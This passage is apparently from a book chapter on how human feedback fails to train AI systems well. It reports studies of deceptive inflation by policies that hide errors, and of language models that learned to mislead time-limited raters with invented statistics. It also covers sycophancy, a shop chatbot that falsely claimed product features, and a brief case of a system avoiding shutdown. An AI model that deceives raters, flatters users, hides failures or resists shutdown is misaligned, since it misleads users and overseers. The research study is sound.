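- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the policy's work by more than they do for the reference policy, and its apparent return is higher.
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the policy's work by less than they do for the reference policy, but its true return is lower.

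Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. If what the rater sees depends only on what happened, a policy that is worse than the best one but looks better must show at least one of these failures. Apparent return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. This difference is larger for the worse policy than for the best one, so the worse policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

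A health assistant could inflate its work by not mentioning that its search for drug interactions failed. It could overjustify by listing every check it made, so that the user stops reading before the sentence telling her to get a blood test.

A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, because they would know how often the agent hides failures and would give accordingly lower ratings to logs that show no failures. But the policy changes throughout training, and raters who judge single answers have little chance to learn how it behaves.

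### Correcting for what the rater believes

If builders knew what the rater believed, they could try to infer the true return from the ratings. Suppose a package produces no message when it installs correctly. The rater values a silent log at 5.5 points, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation succeeded and a 10% chance that the agent never tried. If the builders know from other logs that not trying is worth 1 point, silent success must be worth 6, because $0.9\times 6+0.1\times 1=5.5$.

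When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors. If no other log distinguishes the two cases and the rater thinks they are equally likely, the reward for success with suppression can rise by 20 points and the reward for success without it can fall by 20 without changing any rating. A reward model could learn either set of rewards from the same data, and one of them would train the agent to suppress errors.

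In general, treat $B$ as a matrix that turns the returns of courses of events into the averages that the rater expects. The ratings fix $G$, apart from a constant that doesn't matter, if and only if

$$\ker B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

Here $\ker B$ contains every change to the returns that leaves all the rater's expectations unchanged, and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains every set of returns that can arise by adding up rewards step by step. The true return can be recovered if zero is the only element they share. Lang and colleagues also prove that in this case a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

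They tried the correction in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the best policy in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck, because the ratings in that case were not enough to identify the best policy. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors.

All this assumes that builders can write down a probability for every course of events, which nobody can do for a real conversation. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these probabilities with features, the general properties that raters think in terms of. They describe an early OpenAI experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If builders knew that the raters believed they had seen a grasp, they could credit the approval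 to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did.

In this model, each course of events has a vector $\lambda$ of true feature strengths, and a vector $R$ holds the value of each feature. The true return is $\langle\lambda,R\rangle$, the sum of each feature's strength times its value. The rater believes the strengths are $\epsilon$, which may differ from $\lambda$, and reports $\langle\epsilon,R\rangle$.

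Suppose a rater who cares about accuracy and kindness gives 5 points to an answer she believes is accurate and kind, and 3 to one she believes is accurate but not kind. Accuracy must then be worth 3 points and kindness 2. If the 5-point answer was in fact kind but wrong, the builders can correct its score to 2. They couldn't do this if every answer she rated had seemed both accurate and kind, because the 5 points could then be split between the two in any way.

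Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no such ambiguity. This holds, for example, if the raters' beliefs about what they saw vary enough that adding and scaling them can produce every combination of features that can occur. When choosing what to show raters, the builders can therefore include cases that the raters judge correctly and use them to work out values that apply elsewhere.

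The 2025 paper also relaxes the requirement to know the raters' features exactly. A substitute model can replace the true one if it is complete and can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts that raters use. The suggestion is preliminary, and they report no experiments. The method would also require evidence of what raters believed, which a thumbs up doesn't provide. A company could collect this evidence by asking raters, for instance, whether they thought the assistant had checked for drug interactions.

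### Mistakes that become harder to spot

Raters can also miss information when all of it is on the screen. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people whole texts and programs but limited their time. They used small models that are now far out of date, but they distinguished what raters approved from what was correct.

One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the first model's answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option of running the code. Each group judged its model's answers to 250 questions from both before and after RLHF, without knowing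 which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, and the other from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit. Programs earned a reward by passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

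| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct barely more often than before. In the second row, the readers did worse than chance after training.

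Their effort had not dropped. The readers used all three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the newer programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model supported wrong answers with consistent arguments and plausible invented statistics. Its wrong programs were more tangled, and some passed every test a student wrote. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, the models improved and misled people far less when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, not reinforcement learning in general.

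The size of the effect may not carry over to today's models or to raters with more time. Its direction matters more to a builder, because the raters' error rate changed with training. A company that measures how well its raters judge the health assistant's answers before training should measure it again afterwards, using cases where it knows the correct answer.

### Answers that people like but don't benefit from

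Raters can also understand two answers and still prefer the one that serves them worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which examines *sycophancy*, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. They first measured how often 11 leading models of the time did this. They used posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had decided that the writer had. The models told the writers that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

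Two experiments tested what such answers do to people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict as if they were the person in the wrong, and then read either a flattering or a more critical AI response. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned them to an assistant that flattered or one that didn't.

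| Effect of flattery, in points on a 1–7 scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |

In both experiments, participants gave the flattering assistant quality ratings about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. All six effects are statistically significant. A reward model trained on these ratings would score flattery more highly.

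The imagined conflicts give clearer evidence of whether flattery harmed participants, because outsiders had agreed who was wrong. In the live experiment, nobody heard the other side, so some of those who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues also measured what participants intended to do after one conversation, but not what they did later.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, which is a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values.

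Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 5% of conversations on health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The usual way of distorting beliefs was to agree emphatically with what the user already thought. Making things up was much less common.

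The researchers also looked at conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds.

This comparison is weaker evidence about cause than a randomised experiment. Few users rate anything, and someone who asks for confirmation may just be pleased to get it. Sharma and colleagues add that people may want to defer to the assistant. They also measured potential rather than actual outcomes, because a single conversation seldom shows what happened to the user. Even so, a builder of a health assistant can't assume that thumbs-up clicks are just a noisy measure of benefit, because in some of the most important conversations the worse answer may get more of them.

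### Rating after the consequences

A user who rates health advice immediately has to predict whether it will work, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which shows raters the consequences of the advice before they rate it. An AI model simulates these consequences, since waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes dangerous.

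The idea depends on whose beliefs enter the rating. Let $U(s)$ be the utility that a user can expect from situation $s$, given what she will do next. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim w}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is her belief about the situation after talking to the assistant, and $w$ is the belief of a simulator that has not read the conversation. If the assistant persuades her that supplements will cure her tiredness, it changes $b$ and so raises the foresight value. It cannot raise the hindsight value in this way, because the simulator works from her actual condition and from what she decides to take. The assistant can still raise it by leading her to better decisions, which is the purpose of the advice.

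Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error that remains if raters see the next $N$ steps and prefer outcomes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The difference in value that they act on is then off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible reward per step, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. The limit shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. It covers only what happens after the raters stop watching and doesn't account for errors in the simulated consequences.

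Their experiments mainly used a simulated online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and prefers a low price. The shop's chatbot sees the full details of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1.

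A large language model played the customer, simulated the consequences and compared chatbots, producing 10,000 comparisons for training. In the version called *partial hindsight*, the customer learned only whether the purchase met the requirement. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small model. PPO trains the chatbot on a reward model's scores, and DPO trains it directly on the comparisons. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

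| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight, consequences simulated by the small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

After training on immediate ratings, the chatbot often claimed that products had features they lacked. Its customers were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given in hindsight, the average purchase was worth more than buying nothing, though still far less than the best one available.

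Liang and colleagues then tested a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios. Half the people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other half used one trained on hindsight. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return the purchase.

| Average result | Immediate ratings | Hindsight |
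|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of users with regrets | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. The differences in later ratings and in utility were both about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a change in how a chatbot is trained. Participants received prewritten answers and spent about five minutes on a purchase that cost them nothing. So the study shows that people notice a broken promise once they learn of it, but it can't show how they would judge advice whose results remain unclear.

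### What hindsight leaves unsolved

Hindsight covers a limited period, so an observer looking back after one year would miss the harm from a painkiller that damages the kidneys after five. Suppose each month of a user's life is worth between 0 and 1 point and counts 1% less than the month before. Her future is then worth up to 100 points, and after a year of hindsight the formula above still allows an error of up to 88. If each month counts 10% less, her future is worth up to 10 points and the maximum error is about 2.5. These are worst cases, but they show that a year of hindsight is short for someone who cares about the next decade almost as much as about next month.

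A simulator adds errors of its own. In the shop, even the small model simulated consequences well enough to keep the average utility positive, but it only had to compare a product with a requirement. Predicting what a change of diet will do for a tired patient is much harder. Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the assistant's incentive to mislead the user about the outcome, but the assistant can still steer her towards a treatment that the simulator overrates. With enough training, it might find such treatments just as it finds flaws in a reward model.

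The user also sees only the results of her own choice, not what she missed. Liang and colleagues report a case in which the chatbot trained with partial hindsight told a customer about a suitable dishwasher for $950 but left out another for $770. The customer bought the more expensive one and had no reason to complain. Likewise, a patient who recovers after an expensive treatment won't know whether a week of rest would have worked as well.

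Some people never recognise that anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages Claude had written for them and regretted it, often immediately. But most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, for example by ending a relationship, still held those beliefs. If asked to rate the conversation again later, they would probably give it another thumbs up.

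Finally, the advice may change what a person wants. The theory behind RLHS treats preferences as fixed, so hindsight does not remove the flaw that Hibbard conceded. If the assistant has made a user easier to satisfy, she will still be satisfied a year later. Her doctor might object, because the doctor judges by her blood count, not by how content she is.

### When an observer helps most

An observer's judgement is most useful when the result comes soon and the observer can see it and knows what it means. The results of health advice vary widely in all three respects.

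| Question about the advice | When the answer is available | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reply clear and kind? | At once | The user |
| Did the remedy stop the headache? | Within hours | The user |
| Are these two medicines safe together? | At once | A pharmacist with the full list of medicines |
| Was anaemia causing the tiredness? | After blood tests, and perhaps treatment | A doctor with the results |
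| Did the blood pressure drug prevent a stroke? | After years, if ever | Nobody, for a single patient |

The user is the best judge of the headache, probably better than a doctor who reads the transcript. For drug interactions, her rating reflects little more than how confident the reply sounded, and a bad outcome would reveal a mistake too late to protect her. A pharmacist can judge the reply immediately because reference books already record other patients' experience. Experts can therefore judge a reply without waiting for the outcome when somebody has studied the question before.

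No observer can judge the last row. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of a stroke over ten years from 5% to 4%. At most about one patient in a hundred avoids a stroke because of it, and even a perfect record of each patient's life would not show which one. So nobody can tell whether the advice to take the drug was good for a particular patient. Researchers find such effects by comparing large groups, so the builders should ask doctors whether the advice matches the trials rather than ask patients whether it worked.

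Visibility is the easiest of these conditions for a company to improve. The company can show the doctor the assistant's searches, including the failed ones, along with the reply. But it should record the searches itself. If the assistant writes the record, training will reward whatever makes the record look good, and a doctor with three minutes per case will miss more as the record gets longer.

The company could immediately ask the user who has been tired for two months whether the reply was clear, and use her answer only to train clarity. A doctor could judge the medical content the same day, using the search record, and review the case again when the blood tests come back. The reply that recommended the tests might then score higher than the friendly list of supplements, even if the user had preferred the list.

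## Inferring what people value from the feedback they give

Suppose the tired user picks the friendly list of supplements over the reply that suggested a blood test. She may be afraid of needles, in which case the assistant should look for another kind of test. She may care only about her health and believe that supplements work, in which case she needs facts about them. Or she may have stopped reading after the first reply. Her click looks the same whatever the reason. To infer values from clicks, the builders have to assume something about how a person's values lead to her clicks. This assumption is their *human model*, and every reward model contains one, even if its builders never thought about it.

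### The standard human model

Most builders assume that people usually choose what is best by their own lights, and that they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, the chance of choosing it is

$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options, and $\beta$ stands for how reliably the person chooses. It is unrelated to the weight on the divergence penalty in the RLHF objective, which usually has the same symbol. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always takes the best option. With two options and $\beta=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers call someone who chooses like this *Boltzmann-rational*, because the formula has the same form as Boltzmann's law for the energies of particles in a gas.

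Say the builders think two kinds of user are equally common. For a user who puts health first, the reply with the blood test is worth 3 points and the supplements are worth 1. For a user who puts convenience first, the test is worth 1 and the supplements 2. A new user picks the test. If $\beta=1$, a health-first user does this 88% of the time and a convenience-first user 27% of the time, so the probability that she puts health first rises from 50% to

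$$\frac{0.88}{0.88+0.27}=77\%$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the same click would raise it to only 54%, and with $\beta=5$, to 99%. So the builders' conclusion depends heavily on how reliable they assume she is, and they can't learn her reliability from one click.

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

People reveal what they want in many ways besides comparing answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the formula covers most of them once the builder specifies a set of options and a *grounding*. The options are those the person was choosing from, and they may be implicit. The grounding maps each option to behaviour of the system, which is necessary because only behaviour has a reward.

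When a person switches off a robot, for example, they choose "off" over "do nothing". Doing nothing would let the robot continue along the rest of its planned route, while "off" makes it stand still from then on. The robot can infer that standing still probably has the higher reward, and use this to avoid similar routes later.

Jeon and colleagues wrote mainly about robots, but their scheme carries over to a health assistant:

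| Feedback | What the person could have done instead | Whose reward enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A rater compares two replies | Picked the other reply | The chosen reply |
| A doctor writes a model reply | Written any other reply | The reply she wrote |
| A doctor corrects one step of a treatment plan | Made any other change | The whole plan, adjusted to fit the change |
| A user breaks off a session | Let it go on | The session as it stood when she left |
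| A user gives a thumbs down | Given a thumbs up | The reply she had expected |
| A user writes "no tablets, please" | Written any other instruction | The average plan without tablets |

The thumbs-down row reflects studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot based on how well it did compared with their expectations. A user who is used to excellent answers may therefore give a thumbs down to a reply that would delight a newcomer. Builders who treat the click as a score on a fixed scale will misread the feedback from both users.

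If the pieces of feedback are independent given the person's values, their probabilities multiply, so builders can combine example replies written by a doctor with thousands of clicks. In tests by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative at the start, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. The early advantage of demonstrations makes sense because a reply chosen from a vast number of options can carry far more information than a choice between two.

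When the options are implicit, the builders have to guess what they were. A doctor might leave a new drug out of her example reply because she has never heard of it. A learner built to treat her reply as a choice among all possible replies would infer that she thinks the drug is a bad idea. Jeon and colleagues warn that a system with a wrong model of human behavior may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

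### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to learn both a person's reward function and the human model. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a way of behaving, called a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$ and must infer $R$ from it.

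Take a patient who keeps smoking although his doctor has told him to stop. At least four explanations fit everything he does:

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Doing exactly what he does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By fixed habit, whatever his values might be |
| The opposite of everything he does | As badly as possible |
| Health, pleasure and much else | Fairly well, except when cravings get the better of him |

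Watching him for longer does not help, because all four explanations still fit even if the observer knows what he would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

The usual remedy in science is Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of the smoker has to reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The first three rows of the table each add only a line or two of code to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

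The sensible explanation in the last row probably has to be longer, because it also has to specify where his tastes end and his mistakes begin. Psychologists have found that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much that person will pay for things. This *anchoring* seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would include a great many such details, and people from different cultures disagree about some of them. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that the sensible explanation is longer as a conjecture, since nobody can define "sensible" precisely enough to prove anything about it. If they are right, a standard simplicity rule counts heavily against the sensible explanation. The rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so one that is 30 bits longer starts out about a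 billion times less likely.

They do prove that simplicity is not enough to distinguish a person's values from their opposite. Reversing both the smoker's values and his planner leaves his behaviour unchanged and makes the description only a few bits longer. A system that relied on simplicity alone would have no good reason to believe that patients prefer health to illness. Everitt and colleagues' result about corrupted rewards also applies, so in the worst case such a system loses a great deal whatever it does.

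### How to get around the result

People do work out each other's values, and they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. They suggest building a minimal set of these into AI systems. One might be that when a smoker sincerely says he wishes he could stop, his wish is better evidence of his values than his continued smoking.

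The standard formula already contains normative assumptions. Fixing $\beta$ above zero rules out a smoker who always picks what he likes least. But the formula has no way to represent a craving as a mistake, so it implies that someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day values smoking. It is therefore a reasonable model of a choice between two headache tablets but a poor model of addiction.

Builders can also have a system learn only part of what people value. The theorem concerns a system that has to learn everything a person values and starts with no assumptions about it. The builders of a health assistant can assume that users would rather be well than ill, and use feedback to learn the rest, such as how much inconvenience people will accept for a more certain diagnosis. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that existing methods can perform well on well-specified problems. But no amount of feedback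 will correct the builders' assumption where it is wrong, for instance for a smoker who has thought it over and really prefers to keep smoking.

Language models make a third answer possible because they are trained on millions of accounts of regret, temptation and bad decisions. The theorem still holds, because writing is also behaviour and somebody has to decide to treat it as testimony about what people value. But few people would object to that assumption, and it supplies much of the detail that a list written by hand would lack.

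### Values that refer to a person's own picture of the world

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx points out that people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. One obstacle is that people's values refer to the world as they picture it. The usual reference for this is the LessWrong post *The Pointers Problem*. In its main example, an AI shows someone pictures from two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. Unless the AI already thinks this is important enough to point out, the person probably won't notice and will rank the two worlds about equally, although she would much prefer the one without the genocide.

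So far this resembles the problem of raters who see only part of what happened. But more pictures would not fully solve the pointers problem, because people care about things they never observe directly, such as whether a friend is really happy. These are *latent variables*, quantities in a person's mental model of the world that she estimates from what she sees. If an AI has a different and better model of the world, that model may not contain the same quantities.

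The tired user might say that she wants more energy, and imagine energy as a store that vitamins fill up. The assistant's medical knowledge includes haemoglobin, thyroid hormones, sleep and mood, but no such store, so the assistant has to work out which of these she would care about. It can manage this because she will notice when she feels better. A user who wants to rid his body of unspecified toxins is harder to help. Perhaps nothing in his body matches the word, and the assistant can only guess whether he wants to avoid an illness, feel less guilty about his diet or follow a custom that matters to him.

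Predicting people's judgements more accurately doesn't solve this either. A follow-up post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, notes that even a perfect model of a person's judgement would select the options that look best to her, which may differ from the best ones. The system has to find what her judgement is about. Lang and Forré's idea of taking features from a large AI model depends on such models having learned roughly the concepts that people use. That seems likely for everyday concepts like "headache", but less certain for "a dignified old age", which people understand in different ways.

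### When the human model is slightly wrong

No model of human behavior will be exactly right, so it matters a lot whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Two groups of researchers studied this and came to rather different conclusions.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model predicts, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong. Suppose a learner observes someone walking at 4.8137 kilometres an hour. According to its model, this reveals very little about the person's values. But people with one particular set of values might be a billion times more likely to walk at that exact speed than the model predicts. The speed would then be strong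 evidence for those values, and the learner would miss it.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks that happen to fall exactly on the observed data. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition, *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a person cares more about something, it must not become more likely again as they care even more. Under this condition,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

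Here $\theta^*$ contains the true parameters of the reward, $\tilde\theta$ contains the inferred ones, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The right side averages the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions over the situations the person encounters. Halving this average divergence halves the upper limit on the squared error.

The condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Someone who cares little about health may stay at home when ill, someone who cares more may go to a clinic, and someone who cares a great deal may also stay at home, to avoid catching something in the waiting room.

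Hong and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated people who either underestimated the role of chance or cared too little about the future. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer from their flights where the pad was. As the researchers made the learner's model of people more like the real players, its estimate steadily improved, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible one.

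This is encouraging, but each experiment had just one unknown number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that only one reward fits the data best. A limit that shrinks in proportion to the error can also be too loose to help. Their paper gives a formula that limits the divergence when people discount the future differently from the model. Suppose there are four actions, rewards are at most one point, and the model assumes people value each step at 0.90 of the one before when the true figure is 0.91. The formula then limits the divergence to 8.9. The divergence would be that large if a person always took an action to which the model gave a chance of one in 7,000.

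Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, as Hong and colleagues do, because two rewards can have tiny, nearly identical numbers and still rank all policies in opposite order. Skalse and Abate use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only if both rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that if the discount is even slightly wrong, the standard methods cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the arrows used earlier for correlations.

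This is a consequence of potential-based shaping. Suppose a learner assumes that people value a reward 0.91 times as much for each step it is delayed. It cannot distinguish, from their behaviour, between a waiting room that earns nothing and one that earns 910 points on arrival and loses 1,000 on leaving one step later, since $910-0.91\times1000=0$. If the true figure is 0.90, the second reward gives a net bonus of 10 points per visit. With amounts a thousand times larger, the bonus would be 10,000 points and would outweigh everything else. A slight error in the model of how people's actions change the world has the same effect.

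Skalse and Abate also show that the learner can be badly wrong if its model of behaviour is very slightly off in any other way. This can happen when two people have opposite but very weak preferences. One might choose tea 50.25% of the time and the other 49.75%, so a slight error in the predicted frequencies is enough for the learner to mistake one preference for the other. The paper's distance measure counts this as a complete failure, although neither person cares much about the outcome. A builder can probably accept such errors, as long as nothing later in training magnifies the weak preference.

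Small errors do stay small in some circumstances:

- The person behaves exactly as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. Skalse and Abate prove that for the Boltzmann-rational model, these are the only errors that are guaranteed to be harmless.
- The model is wrong only about $\beta$. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that this leaves the ranking of policies intact, since it just stretches or shrinks all the rewards. In RLHF the scale still matters, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty.
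- The builders restrict the possible rewards so that the waiting room can't hold a hidden bonus. Skalse and Abate suggest this, but note that the true reward must remain among the possibilities.
- The smoothness condition holds and only one reward fits the data.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Skalse and Abate ask what builders can guarantee for every possible reward, while Hong and colleagues show what tends to happen with a simple reward and ordinary human biases. A reward model is closer to the case that worries Skalse and Abate, since a large neural network can represent a vast range of rewards. Its builders could check whether the choice of human model matters by fitting the reward model under two or three plausible models of human behavior and seeing whether the ranking of replies changes.

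### When a learned reward treats means as ends

One common error in the human model is to treat something people choose for its later benefits as something they value in itself. For example, an AI sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, the AI should cook vegetables more often, but if she is thinking of her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* opens with this example and shows how the usual way of learning rewards confuses the two cases, and how much damage this can do.

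The paper's main example has three states. Put in terms of the health assistant, they are:

- *Ordinary life*, worth 0 per step. A patient who seeks a blood test has a chance $\varepsilon$ of getting one at each step.
- *The test*, worth −1 because it is unpleasant. The patient can go on to treatment or have another test.
- *Treatment*, worth $M$. Afterwards she returns to ordinary life.

Let $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $M=10$. The best policy always moves on. The patient waits an average of ten steps for a test, then spends one step on the test and one on treatment. The total reward over these twelve steps is 9, or 0.75 per step.

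People judge a state by both its immediate reward and where it leads, and the *value* of a state includes both. A patient at the test has been spared ten steps of waiting, each worth 0.75 less than average, so the test is worth 7.5 more than ordinary life. Treatment brings 10 points in a step that would bring 0.75 on average, so it is worth 9.25 more than ordinary life.

Now a rater compares two short records that both start in ordinary life. One ends at the test and the other ends in ordinary life. The rater scores each record by adding the reward so far to the value of the final state. The reward so far is equal, so she prefers the one that ends at the test by 7.5 points and picks it 99.9% of the time. When she compares treatment with another test, she prefers treatment by 1.75 points and picks it 85% of the time.

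The usual method assumes that she counted only the rewards earned within each record, including the one for the final state. The only rewards that would then reproduce her choices are 0, 7.5 and 9.25, or those numbers with the same constant added to each. These are the values, which the learner has mistaken for rewards.

| Policy | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
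| Move on from every state | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| Get to the test and stay there | 7.50 | −1 |

Training on the learned reward therefore selects the policy that tests the patient forever, the worst one available. The fault lies entirely in the human model, since the rater made no systematic mistake. She knew that the test was unpleasant and that it led to treatment, and she chose sensibly.

If the learned reward is a mixture of the true reward and the value, value only has to make up more than about 22% of the mixture for the policy to get stuck at the test. With $M=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the threshold falls to 0.2%. In general, the danger is greatest when the real goal gives a high reward but is hard to return to, while some step towards it is easy to repeat and gives little reward.

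In an earlier experiment with Atari games, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also imagines an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, and later for longer. A system that earned reward for each minute of resistance could keep asking for one minute without ever curing the patient. A similar system that earned reward for steps towards shutdown might even avoid being shut down.

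The theorem covers only the three-state example. The confusion does no harm in the simplest form of RLHF, where an episode is a single reply. The policy then has no intermediate state to stay in, and a rater who considers where the reply will lead is doing what the builders want. The confusion becomes dangerous when the assistant looks after someone for weeks and is scored at every step.

Better comparisons can prevent the confusion. If two records end in the same state, whatever the rater expects to happen next cancels out, and only the rewards along the way can explain her choice. Suppose both records end in treatment after the same number of steps, but one contains two tests and the other contains one test and a step of ordinary life. The rater prefers the second by one point and picks it 73% of the time, which shows that a test has a negative reward. Comparing two records that both end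 in ordinary life, one of which began with treatment, shows the 10 points in the same way. This works even if her expectations are wrong, for instance if she overestimates what supplements can do. With Alice, the assistant could ask which dish she would choose if both were equally healthy.

Builders can also correct the human model. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy model people who count both past rewards and expected future ones, and show that an AI can infer these people's goals whatever they believe about the future. The records must be varied enough, because comparisons that all stop one step after the same starting point reveal only values.

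The instructions given to raters also matter. If raters score each step against the best step available at that moment, moving on from the test scores 0 and staying there scores −1.75, so the best policy doesn't change. But *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* cites experiments by Knox and others in which agents did poorly when the learned scores only approximated these ideal scores.

### Are systematic errors in ratings fatal?

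Yudkowsky has argued that any attempt to train a powerful AI on human feedback will fail because raters make regular, predictable mistakes. The most accurate model of their ratings will include those mistakes. He claims that an AI that learned and maximised the ratings perfectly would kill the raters.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, one participant asks why a small, predictable error in a reward model would be a catastrophe, if people would lose value only in the places where the model is wrong. The other agrees that an approximation is good enough if it is roughly right everywhere, but thinks that human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. Even in everyday life, people remember a day at a theme park for the rides, although they spent most of it in queues.

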